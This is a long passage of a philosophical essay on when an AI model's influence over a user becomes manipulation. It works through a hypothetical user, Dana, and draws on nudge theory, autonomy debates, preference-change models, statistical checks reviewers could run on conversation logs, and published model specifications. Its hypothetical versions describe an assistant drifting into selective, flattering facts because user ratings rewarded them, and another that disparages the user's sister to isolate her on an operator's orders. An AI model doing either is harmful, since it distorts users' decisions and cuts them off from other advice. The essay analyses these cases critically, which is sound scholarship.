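Much of the argument about influencing people for their own good concerns nudges, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards a better option without removing the others. A cafeteria might, for example, put salad at eye level.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, distinguishes helping people towards ends they already have from steering them towards ends that somebody else thinks are better. Thaler and Sunstein mostly defend helping people towards their own ends. The salad may help a customer who already wants to eat well, but Dana wanted to keep her job. Defending version B in the same way would require showing that resigning served something else she already wanted, and that only a mistake was keeping her in teaching.

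Her resignation can't itself be the evidence of that mistake. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) discusses a proposal to put smaller plates in cafeterias, on the theory that large plates distort people's sense of how much they are taking. Customers took less food and were just as satisfied. But perhaps the small plates only made large helpings look greedy, in which case the nudge introduced a bias instead of removing one. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) objects that Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by what people would prefer without their errors, but behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options to recover.

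Defenders of nudges also point out that every choice has to be presented somehow. A surgeon must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and an assistant can't mention every fact about teaching at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man riding a crowded subway to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out the door. Likewise, the need to select facts doesn't entitle an assistant to select them by which ones earn a thumbs-up.

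Sarah Buss argues more generally that manipulation has little to do with autonomy. A manipulator doesn't take away people's choices and normally relies on them to choose. She also argues that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since it is common, often benign, and perhaps necessary to romance. One could reply that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve their own ends even when they still choose. One could also accept that manipulation in a courtship is harmless without excusing other kinds. Buss's argument shows that an assistant needn't avoid all charm. But it doesn't help the operator in version C, because Dana was using a subscription service and never agreed to a courtship.

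The best case for benevolent manipulation is still Irving's trick, which stops Tonya from going back to an abusive partner. She had decided for herself to leave, so the trick supported her decision, and a defender could say that it briefly reduced her autonomy to protect it overall. Massimo Renzo still objects that Irving imposes the achievement of her goal on her, when she should be free to decide whether to pursue it. That seems right, but most people would forgive Irving. Dana wasn't in that kind of danger, and in versions B and C she hadn't made a decision for the manipulation to support.

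Pettigrew also thinks it would be wrong for a government to nudge people into ends that they haven't chosen and wouldn't choose, and suggests that this may hold for anyone with great power over a person's life. A developer whose assistant advises hundreds of millions of people comes close to having that kind of power. If benefiting people were enough to justify influencing them this way, the developer would be deciding what was good for all of them.

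### She is glad it happened

Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether the people it affects end up better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew interprets this as the judgment those people would make after the nudge if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational biases.

He shows why this isn't enough by describing someone who prefers to remain childless but adopts after a government nudge. The new parent loves the child and is now glad of the nudge. The nudge therefore passes the test, although it went against what the person wanted and produced the values by which the parent now approves of it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test may give no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes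 the economist Robert Sugden's example of a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Any nudge that changes his mind then counts as an improvement.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) provides evidence that assistants can shift preferences in this way. People in the study talked to an AI every day for a month. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the share who preferred AI for such conversations rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent. It rose from 24.9 to 34.4 percent among people who could discuss anything, and hardly changed among those assigned to other topics. Some people may have discovered that they liked these conversations, but the study found the support better only when people had chosen it, and preferences shifted even among those who hadn't. If an operator had asked participants at the end whether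 they wanted more of these conversations, their answers would partly have reflected how the month of talking to the AI had changed their preferences.

A more demanding standard is reflective endorsement, a person's approval of an influence after learning how it worked and thinking it over. Anthropic's constitution uses a similar idea to decide which kinds of reliance are acceptable. Like the disclosure test, this standard would expose some problems. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy notes that manipulation can taint people's judgments about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. Further reflection doesn't solve this, because the new judgments could be tainted too.

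### Judging approval by its history

One way to resolve this is to look at how the person came to approve. Philosophers support this approach by imagining two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, but brainwashers implanted them in the other. Both would say they were content, so if only one is autonomous, the difference must lie in their histories.

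John Christman proposed three conditions in 1991, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes. Slightly simplified, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. They did not resist its development when they paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if they had.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
3. Their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

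These conditions fit version B quite well at first. Dana didn't notice that her ratings determined which facts she heard, and in the first month she would probably have objected if she had. But the process also changed what she would object to. By the sixth month, she might have said that she was tired of hearing reasons to stay. Christman's conditions therefore work better if we ask whether Dana would have objected before the process began. It is also unclear whether months of agreeable conversation "inhibit self-reflection", which raises the difficulty about impaired reasoning again.

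Mele objected that the addiction specialist meets all three conditions and is still stuck with her addiction. In his own later account, as Weimer explains it, Mele considers whether a desire arose in a way that bypassed the person's capacities for control over their mental life, and whether the bypassing left them practically unable to get rid of the desire. This works well for brainwashing, but in Dana's case it is again hard to say what was bypassed.

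Christman has since revised his view and now counts a desire as autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on how it arose. This is close to reflective endorsement, and Weimer's objection applies to both. How people respond to their history depends on their present minds, so the twins would respond identically. Someone who implants a value deeply enough can make it the starting point for all the victim's later reflection.

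Some philosophers accept that the twins are equally autonomous and that only their present minds matter. On that view, though, the operator in version C could escape criticism by changing Dana more thoroughly.

### Which Dana should do the judging?

Carroll and colleagues formalize this problem with a model in which a system's actions can change a person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each state has its own way of scoring what happens. Standard methods assume one fixed way of scoring, but in this model someone has to choose which state's scores count.

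Suppose that without influence, Dana stays in teaching, which her original self rates 6. With influence, she leaves, which her original self rates 4 and her later self rates 9. We assume both selves use the scale the same way.

| Who judges | Without influence | With influence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana as she was at the start | 6 | 4 | Don't influence |
| Dana as she is at the end | 6 | 9 | Influence |
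| Both, each with a veto | – | The original self objects | Don't influence |

Without influence, Dana doesn't change, so her rating at the end is still 6.

If the user's final self does the scoring, the system has what Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche", since it can get a high score by making the user easy to please. They note that training on human feedback resembles this choice, because raters compare replies after reading them. Scoring each moment as the user would at that moment isn't much safer. In their toy example, Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that if the changed person's average score is higher in the long run, a system that maximises these scores will bring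 about the change once it plans far enough ahead, which is a concern for relationships that last for years.

The original self isn't a reliable judge either. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would keep him one and reconvert him if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern that an assistant that holds users to their present values may prevent experiences that help people grow.

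A veto for every self avoids these dangers. Carroll and colleagues call influence "unambiguously desirable" if every state the person could reach would score it at least as highly as doing nothing:

Score(θ, influence) ≥ Score(θ, doing nothing), for every reachable state θ.

Dana's original self prefers 6 to 4, so the influence fails. But so would a good deal of education. Imagine a student who would rather drop mathematics, rates a life with it at 4 and a life without it at 6, and after two years of patient teaching rates it at 9. The numbers are the same as Dana's, yet few people would want the teacher to give up. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the only policy to pass would be doing nothing, and that some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to influence people.

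A veto can also be too permissive. Pettigrew describes someone who rates becoming a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. After adopting, they rate parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. They favour adopting both before and after, so a veto would not prevent it. But if they had remained childless, they would have been far happier and would have kept rating their life at 120.

Pettigrew's solution is a weighted average of the person's ratings at different times. If the would-be parent gives the present self three quarters of the weight, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120. For Dana, if w is the weight on her original self, leaving scores 4w + 9(1 − w), which beats 6 only if w is below 0.6. So the influence is acceptable with equal weights but not with Pettigrew's three quarters. He thinks the weights are largely for the person to set, within some moral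 limits, but admits that many people have never set them and that others would find them hard to discover. Averaging also leaves part of the original problem, because the more delighted an influence leaves people, the more easily it counts as acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. They also observe that changing the story behind an example can change our verdict even when the ratings stay the same, as it did with Dana and the student. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their work, argues that we also need a way to evaluate changes in preference, since influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. The ratings don't show how the change came about. The teacher used explanations that the student could test, and the student could talk to anyone else about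 whether to continue.

The model also cannot directly express a preference about being influenced, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. Such preferences may help explain why education seems acceptable. At the start, Dana would have rated leaving at 4, but she might happily have agreed to nine months of balanced discussion that could end with her leaving. She would hardly have agreed to nine months of being discouraged from seeing her sister. Asking the original Dana about the method rather than the outcome therefore allows her to change without letting the assistant choose the result. This test won't settle every case, since some children object to being taught at all.

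### How much weight approval can bear

Dana is glad in all four versions, so her approval doesn't help distinguish them. Disapproval would be more informative. An influence that changes people's values tends to make them approve of it, so if they object anyway, that is a stronger sign that something went wrong. The objection still has to be about the influence, which is why the rating rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) count regret only if the user connects it to the AI.

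Dana's approval counts for more if she gives it after seeing the whole pattern, some time after her last conversation with the assistant, and after talking it over with someone else. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, accepts that talking to an AI companion can prompt useful self-reflection. But a companion has only the user's account to go on and tends to agree with it, so it is poorly placed to correct self-deception. Dana's sister could at least remember what Dana used to say about teaching.

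A reviewer should also be careful with the reasons people give. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people said urgency was the main reason they wanted AI help with an email, but urgency didn't predict which emails they wanted help with. Dana might sincerely say that the assistant persuaded her with good arguments when its warmth had mattered more.

The assistant should respect her present wishes about what happens next. Now that she runs a business, it should help her with that rather than try to turn her back into the teacher she was nine months ago. She may also forgive the operator in version C, but that wouldn't show the operator had treated her properly.

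## Applying the tests to hundreds of conversations

Someone who read only a few messages from each version of Dana's story would probably object most to version D, while someone who read all 200 conversations and the operator's instructions would probably object most to version C and might not object to D at all. Two readers applying the same test can therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on how much they read.

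### How acceptable messages add up

A few sentences can be manipulative together even when none of them is manipulative alone. Cohen imagines someone reporting a blunder to a person who is certain to blame Y for it. The speaker waits a few sentences before mentioning that Z was responsible, and by then the listener is too angry with Y to calm down completely. Every sentence is true, but their order makes them manipulative. In another case, someone who needs help from a person susceptible to flattery praises them at every opportunity, though only for things the flatterer really admires. Cohen uses both cases to show that manipulation can be truthful. The flattery case also shows why it matters how much of the exchange we judge at once, since any one of the compliments would seem ordinary by itself.

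Some philosophers have also studied small effects that add up across a population. Anne Barnhill, in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, recommends evaluating the effects of online influence on public opinion and elections as well as on individuals. In another chapter, Adam Pham, Alan Rubel and Clinton Castro describe "emergent manipulation", the manipulation of a group that doesn't reduce to the manipulation of its members. Their main example is a 2010 campaign in Trinidad and Tobago that encouraged young people not to vote. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica promoted it, expecting that young Indo-Caribbeans would vote anyway because their parents would tell them to, and that young Afro-Caribbeans would stay at home. The firm's chief executive boasted that the campaign had swung the election by about 6 percent, though he was known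 for exaggerating.

Pham and his co-authors think that such a campaign can manipulate an electorate without seriously undermining any one voter's autonomy. They add that it doesn't matter which people stay at home. Similarly, the assistant in version B could have replaced ten of its favourable facts with ten others without changing the pattern. But in an election the small effects are spread over many people, each of whom may have little to complain about, whereas in version B they all fall on Dana.

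### Two hundred small changes to one belief

A calculation shows how much small effects could change Dana's belief. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 12 percent chance that she would be better off running a business. The odds of a belief are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are convenient because an independent piece of evidence of a given strength adds the same amount to them, whatever the person believed before.

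Assume that each conversation adds 0.02 to the log-odds, that the additions never wear off, and that nothing else affects the belief. Then:

- Log-odds at the start: ln(0.12 ÷ 0.88) = −1.99
- Log-odds after 200 conversations: −1.99 + (200 × 0.02) = 2.01
- Probability after 200 conversations: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2.01) = 0.88

Dana's belief goes from 12 percent to about 88 percent. The first conversation moves it by a fifth of a percentage point, and no conversation moves it by more than half a point, even in the middle, where it changes fastest. A reviewer who investigated only conversations that changed a belief by at least a full point would investigate none of hers.

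This doesn't yet show that anything went wrong. An addition of 0.02 is the right response to a fact that is about 2 percent more likely to turn up if the belief is true than if it is false. Two hundred such facts, if independent, would together be about 55 times more likely if the belief were true, so someone who started at 12 percent should end near 88 percent. The balanced assistant in version A could therefore produce this curve. If the assistant had repeated one fact 200 times, however, Dana should have counted it only once. The facts in version B may all have been different, but she would still have been wrong to give them full weight, because an assistant that looks for favourable facts will find some whether or not resigning is a good idea.

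So a reviewer can't tell whether the influence was legitimate just from how far Dana moved. The reviewer also has to ask how much new evidence she received and how the assistant chose it.

The assumption that the effects never wear off makes a great difference. Suppose instead that only 95 percent of the accumulated shift survives from one conversation to the next. The shift then approaches a ceiling, at which each conversation adds as much as Dana loses before the next one:

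Ceiling = amount added ÷ share lost = 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4

That takes her from 12 percent to about 17 percent. She is nearly there after 60 conversations, and the other 140 hardly matter.

| Added to log-odds by each conversation | Share of the shift that survives to the next | Belief after 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 44% |
| 0.02 | 95% | 17% |
| 0.04 | 95% | 23% |

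Halving the share lost raises the ceiling by the same amount as doubling the size of each addition, so persistence matters as much as size. These rates are invented, and only experiments can show how long an assistant's influence lasts.

The model may also help explain why isolation is so harmful. People return to their earlier views partly because somebody reminds them of the other side, as Dana's sister might have done every week. By discouraging those calls, the assistant in version C could make its influence last longer without making any message more persuasive. If the share of its influence that survived rose from 95 to 99 percent, Dana would end at 44 percent instead of 17.

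Real conversations wouldn't all have the same effect. Dana might tire of the subject, or might give the assistant more weight as she came to trust it. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, cites a study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. If Dana's trust grew in the same way, a constant 0.02 would overstate the effect of the early conversations compared with the later ones.

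### How many facts it takes to see a skew

To check whether the assistant's advice was one-sided, a reviewer can count the facts it mentioned on each side. Suppose that 40 of the 200 conversations dealt with resigning, and that the assistant mentioned five relevant facts in each. Suppose also that each fact an even-handed assistant mentions is equally likely to be for or against resigning, independently of the others. Six of the 32 equally likely sequences of five facts contain at least four for resigning, so an even-handed assistant would produce such a sequence in about 19 percent of these conversations.

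An assistant that chose favourable facts 70 percent of the time would produce a lopsided conversation about 53 percent of the time. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of a skew, and nearly half of the skewed assistant's conversations would not look lopsided.

The reviewer can learn much more from all 40 conversations together. An even-handed assistant would mention about 100 favourable facts out of 200. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number typically varies by chance, is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. A count of 140 favourable facts would be 5.7 standard deviations above 100. An even-handed assistant would have less than a one in ten million chance of producing a count that high.

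That figure overstates how confident the reviewer should be if the facts in a conversation tend to favour the same side. When Dana asks what would be good about working for herself, the assistant should give her five favourable facts, which reflect her question more than any leaning in the assistant. In the extreme case, where each conversation is entirely for or entirely against resigning, the reviewer has only 40 independent observations, and 28 favourable conversations out of 40 is just 2.5 standard deviations from an even split. The reviewer should count answers to one-sided questions separately, which also keeps the advice Dana requested in version D from being mistaken for the drift in B.

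### What if the evidence is itself lopsided?

An even split is fair only if the case for each side is about equally good. Suppose that 70 percent of the facts relevant to Dana's decision favour leaving. Then we should expect 140 out of 200 from an assistant that reports the evidence in proportion, and 100 would be more than six standard deviations too low. If 60 percent of the facts favour leaving, 140 is 2.9 standard deviations too high, which is suspicious but much less striking. The reviewer can use this arithmetic only to measure how far the assistant departed from a baseline that someone else has to supply.

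Nobody is obviously entitled to supply it. The operator may profit from one answer, and the developer knows little about teaching. Careers advisers know more but may disagree. Dana knows her situation best, but she is consulting the assistant partly because she doesn't know what to consider. Counting also gives a shorter commute as much weight as the loss of a pension.

Barnhill discusses a political case with the same difficulty. In 2012, Barack Obama's campaign recorded which issues potential supporters cared about most and told them his positions on those issues. Barnhill assumes for the sake of argument that every message was true and informative. The voters may still have been getting too partial a picture, depending on how much a voter ought to know about a candidate. Voters have little time for campaign material, and learning about the issues they care about might be the best use of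 that time.

The same defence justifies some of what a good assistant does. If Dana cares about her pension, the assistant should talk about pensions more than it would with someone else, including when the news is bad. In version B, however, the assistant chose facts by whether she would like the answer. A reviewer can tell the two apart by checking whether the assistant also left out unwelcome facts about her favourite subjects.

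An analyst can sometimes avoid choosing a baseline by looking for a change over time. Suppose 55 of the first 100 facts favoured resigning, and 85 of the last 100 did. The difference is about 4.6 standard deviations, and it needs explaining whatever the right proportion is. There may be an innocent explanation, such as new orders from several customers. But if nothing in Dana's situation had changed except her ratings, the early and late advice couldn't both be proportionate to the evidence. This comparison wouldn't detect a bias that had been constant from the first day.

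### Dana's four versions, test by test

The table below applies each test to all nine months. "Yes" means the test gives grounds for objecting to the influence.

| Test | A: balanced advice | B: drifting facts | C: isolation | D: requested pressure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted reasoning or attention | No: it covered both sides | Yes: reasons to stay faded away | Yes: she undervalued other people's advice | Partly: one-sided, but she knew it | The relevant facts, and when the assistant mentioned them |
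| Hidden influence | No, except perhaps the total | Yes: the method and the total | Yes: the purpose | No: she asked for it | Logs, instructions, and what Dana knew |
| Counterfactual disclosure | No: an explanation would change little | Yes for the trend, no for one message | Yes: she would probably have called her sister more | No: the plan was hers | How she would have reacted at the start |
| Pressure or exploited weakness | No | Unclear: she liked good news | Yes: it used her growing isolation | Yes, but she asked for pressure | Its replies when she disagreed or turned elsewhere |
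| Undue influence, by analogy | No: the transcripts explain the result | Partly: free to seek advice, but not fully informed | Yes: the operator has no good explanation | No, if it kept checking her consent and gave the other side before she resigned | Transcripts and the operator's explanation |
| Human intent | No | No: nobody planned it | Yes: the operator's | No: the aim was Dana's | Instructions and training decisions |
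| Carelessness about reasons | Depends on training | Yes: ratings chose the facts | Yes: it served the subscription | Yes, at her request | The same situation with different ratings |
| Lack of consent | No: she wanted advice | Yes: she never agreed to the selection | Yes: she never agreed to isolation | No, until she withdraws it | Dated records of her requests |
| Later dissatisfaction | No | No | No | No | Dana's answer |
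| Her original objection to the method | No | Probably yes | Yes | No | Her view, or similar people's, at the start |

Even in version A, Dana may not realise how far nine months of conversation have changed her mind. That alone doesn't make the influence hidden. Few people can say how much each of their teachers affected them, and that doesn't make a good education suspect. Not knowing how much she has changed is more serious in version B, because she also doesn't know what method the assistant used and so can't correct for it.

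Version D counts as careless influence because the assistant repeated one side of the case without regard to whether it still reflected Dana's reasons. Klenk accepts that influence can be manipulative and harmless, so a "yes" here isn't enough reason to condemn it. The verdict on undue influence is conditional because Dana's request explains the months of pressure but wouldn't adequately explain her resignation if the assistant had never checked whether she still wanted it.

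In version C, Dana had a distorted view of her sister's and her colleague's judgment, even though the assistant might have been perfectly fair about the business. A reviewer who considered only facts about resigning would miss this distortion.

The evidence in the last column is scattered. Dana has the conversations, the operator has its instructions, and the developer has the training records. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 30 experts about AI systems that carry out long tasks. They argue that people overseeing these systems need to follow the whole course of action, but often see only the final output, and another company may hold the logs. They also warn that detailed records can become a form of surveillance. That concern applies here, because nine months of Dana's conversations would include remarks about her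 sister, who never agreed to have them kept or reviewed. A reviewer may need only the dates and a tally of arguments, and could read the full text only if the tally looked odd.

### Features instead of a definition

Adding up the plain objections in the table gives nine for version C, six for B, two for D and none for A. Most readers would probably rank the versions in the same order after seeing everything. Some philosophers deny that manipulation has a definition at all, and their views might seem to justify scoring the versions this way.

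Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". People associate the word with deception, pressure, shrewdness, interference with deliberation and several other things, but none of these is sufficient for manipulation and no single one is necessary. Cohen develops a similar view, on which manipulation is a cluster concept. We recognise cases by how closely they resemble clear examples, and underlying all of them is the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the metaphor fits better the more an influence has features such as these:

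- The influencer means to work on the person as if they were a mechanism.
- The influence gets inside the person's head.
- It exploits a psychological vulnerability.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects the person doesn't want.
- It departs from what one would expect in that situation.

A list of features fits Dana's case better than a sharp definition does. Version C has nearly all the features. Version B lacks the intention but has several of the others, so we can call it a less clear case of manipulation without deciding exactly where manipulation begins. But the list doesn't settle everything, because whether Dana "wants" the effects depends on whether we ask her at the beginning or the end.

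A total would also be a poor measure of how bad an influence is. For Cohen, the features show how closely an influence resembles typical manipulation, and he doesn't think manipulation is typically bad. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He emphasises manipulation's use as a "social lubricant", for example in helping people past psychological barriers when argument would only make things worse. A tutor who calms a nervous student with well-timed praise might score higher than an adviser who openly gives careless advice about a pension, but the advice could do far more damage.

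Another problem is double counting. Most of the six objections to version B come from Dana not knowing that her ratings determined which evidence she saw. This makes the influence hidden, explains why disclosure would have changed things, and means she never consented. Adding these up as separate offences is the same mistake Dana would make if she heard one argument 200 times and counted it as 200 arguments.

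Barnhill avoids both problems by suggesting that we look for the objectionable feature instead of a definition. In her chapter, she first asks whether the influence is covert, misleading, or skewed in one direction, or whether it plays on a weakness. She then asks whether that feature is objectionable between the particular people involved, and only after that whether anyone should prevent it. She worries that insisting on a definition would exclude harmful influence from consideration just because a journalist or an activist had used the wrong word for it.

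*Defining Manipulation* (2025) also denies that there is a single definition, but it offers a working one, under which manipulation fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Barnhill's questions are more useful to a reviewer, who would have to decide how much respect for reflection is enough to apply the working definition. Her questions also separate problems that need different remedies. If the problem in version B is a skewed selection, someone can correct the selection without first proving that the assistant manipulated Dana.

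Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, goes further in the same direction. On her view, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the person has against interference. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, discusses her examples of a saleswoman who shows a customer the suits before the ties so that the ties will seem cheap, and a basketball player who taunts an opponent into taking bad shots. Gibert thinks both make someone reason worse but do nothing wrong.

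Parmer replies that many people do object to such tactics, and that when they are acceptable, the conventions of competition may explain why. If that is right, the examples don't help an operator much, because Dana isn't competing with her assistant and has no reason to be on guard against it.

Parmer also objects that Gibert gives no general theory of the rights she relies on. In one of Gibert's cases, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled, but Parmer thinks Gibert introduces this right only to deal with the case. This is a fair criticism of a philosophical theory, but it matters less to a developer, which can decide what its assistant owes people and tell them.

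The assistant in version C would breach a duty not to mislead as soon as it made an unfair remark about Dana's sister. The assistant in version B could also breach it, because a long run of true facts in favour of leaving suggests that there are few reasons to stay. But if the duty covered only single statements, as it might if someone wrote it to prevent lies, the assistant in version B would comply with it throughout the nine months.

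Barnhill's questions and Gibert's specific wrongs support a checklist rather than a single score, because one serious problem can be enough to make the influence illegitimate. If an assistant hides a fee from a user, the fact that it applied no pressure and had the user's consent for everything else does not excuse hiding the fee.

### Which tests work at which scale

Proof of a human aim counts at any scale, so an instruction to isolate a user is objectionable whether the assistant follows it once or 200 times. But intent can't be a requirement, because version B would then be acceptable however much of it a reviewer read. A clear lie or threat is objectionable even in a single message. The consent test also applies to long relationships, but consent can expire, so a reviewer should look for the latest evidence of what Dana wanted as well as her original request.

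The tests for distorted attention, hidden influence, counterfactual disclosure and carelessness work here only if the reviewer applies them to a long stretch of the relationship. Nagging and the exploitation of a growing dependence also take time to show. The comparison with undue influence needs no change because it already covers the whole relationship.

Two tests fail no matter how many conversations there are. All four versions would pass the literal bypassing test, and we can't tell them apart by Dana's satisfaction at the end. It is better to ask what she would have said at the beginning about the method, although the answer will often be a guess.

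Judging more conversations together isn't always better. If the assistant once told Dana to ignore chest pains, that reply would barely change an average over 200 conversations, so a reviewer should look for the worst message as well as the overall pattern. Even a complete transcript doesn't settle every case. Gorin's man with the diary gave two months of good advice to prepare for a lie he never told, and a reviewer could discover that plan only by reading the diary.

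It can also be unclear where the relationship begins and ends. The developer may replace the underlying model twice in nine months but keep the same name, voice and notes about Dana. Dana still sees one adviser and extends her trust to each new model. A reviewer who assessed each model separately would split her nine months into three shorter records, and the drift might be too small to detect in any of them.

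## Writing the rule into a model specification

An assistant has to choose its next reply without the full record a reviewer would have. Developers guide that choice partly through a model specification, a published statement of how their models should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it uses the document in training, though Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec, whose newest edition came out on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) lists its core values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

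Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft code of conduct that Microsoft intends to use from 2027. The draft focuses on keeping people in meaningful control of very capable AI. That is a different problem from how an assistant changes its user's mind, since an assistant could accept every correction and shutdown and still tell its user only what they like to hear.

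### What the published texts cover

Both Anthropic and OpenAI separate the rules an operator can change from those it can't. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) does this by ranking instructions. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from operators (whom OpenAI calls developers), then users' instructions, and finally guidelines that the context of a conversation can override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared this edition with an earlier one and found the ranking essentially unchanged. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does and give it a persona, but not turn it against the users it is serving.

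The table matches the most relevant passages to the tests of manipulation.

| Passage | Closest test | What it governs | Can an operator change it? | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: don't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass rational agency | Impaired reasoning; exploited weakness | Mostly a message | Not against users' interests | Inventing a deadline to get a signature |
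| Anthropic: be suspicious of influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing | Hidden influence | A message or a relationship | It may keep instructions confidential, but not have Claude deceive users harmfully | Recommending a product for a reason Claude would hide |
| Anthropic: support only reliance the user would endorse on reflection | Reflective endorsement | A relationship | It may offer a companion persona, within the same limits | Encouraging a lonely user to drop other sources of support |
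| OpenAI: no use of its models for manipulation or undermining autonomy | None, because it doesn't define manipulation | Either | No | Isolating users to keep their subscriptions |
| OpenAI, 2025: no objectives of the model's own, such as selling OpenAI's plans | Intent | Mostly a message | No | Pressing a paid plan on someone short of money whom the free one suits |
| OpenAI, 2026: don't tell people what they want to hear | Carelessness about reasons | Mostly a message | Probably, since most rules are adjustable defaults | Praising a weak business plan |
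| OpenAI, 2026: support human agency | Impaired reasoning, broadly understood | Mostly a relationship | Yes, within firm limits | Making a user less able to decide alone |

Under Anthropic's ban on manipulation, Claude may still appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It can comfort a grieving user or describe lung cancer frankly to a smoker, though deciding what is relevant takes judgment. Anthropic also specifically bars operators from having Claude manipulate users against their interests, for instance through false urgency or threats. The operator in version C might reply that Dana was better off with a single adviser who knew her well. The general ban would still apply, because it has no exception for manipulation that benefits people.

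In its passage on disclosure, Anthropic tells Claude that if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, "something has likely gone wrong". This asks the model itself to apply half of the counterfactual disclosure test. It works well for version C, where the assistant would have to admit that it was disparaging Dana's sister to protect a subscription. In version B, the assistant had no such aim to be uncomfortable about. If training had changed what it considered relevant, it might be comfortable describing its advice, like Noggle's sincere advertiser.

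OpenAI bars its model from having objectives of its own, including revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models, but the ban doesn't mention revenue for an operator. OpenAI could hardly forbid that, because its examples include a chatbot that sells cars and a shop that tells its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products without disparaging competitors. Customers expect this from a shop, but Dana had no reason to expect it from an adviser. The operator's aim in version C would therefore have to fall under the broader commitment against manipulation, which Mowshowitz reports OpenAI left unchanged in the new edition.

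Version B is harder to catch. Anthropic's honesty rules cover selective framing, but only when Claude intentionally creates a false impression. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should give critical feedback when appropriate. That year's Model Spec counted selective emphasis as a form of steering. This describes what happened to Dana well, except that the assistant in version B had no agenda. OpenAI's 2026 instruction not to tell people what they want to hear fits version B best because it doesn't depend on an agenda. But a reviewer who checked each fact separately still wouldn't notice a breach, since each one is true.

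OpenAI is stricter about politics. Under the October 2025 edition, a model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but nothing designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may give him general arguments and information on subjects he cares about, but it may not tailor the persuasion to him, even with his consent, because anyone could then get such material by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Someone could also pose as Dana to learn how to press her to resign, but political campaigns have much more to gain from such impersonation, so there is less reason to refuse her request in version D.

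### Reliance and reflection

Anthropic and OpenAI address whole relationships most directly when they write about reliance. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then just supply it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping them find support elsewhere. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's model specification similarly discouraged behaviour that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance.

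OpenAI has since added rules for teenagers. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update on how a model should relate to teenagers. Fried and Mills (2026), in *ChatGPTeens*, report that the teen version of ChatGPT limits human-like relationships and tries to encourage real-world ones. Such rules are easier to justify for teenagers than for adults, who may reasonably want a companion that talks like a person.

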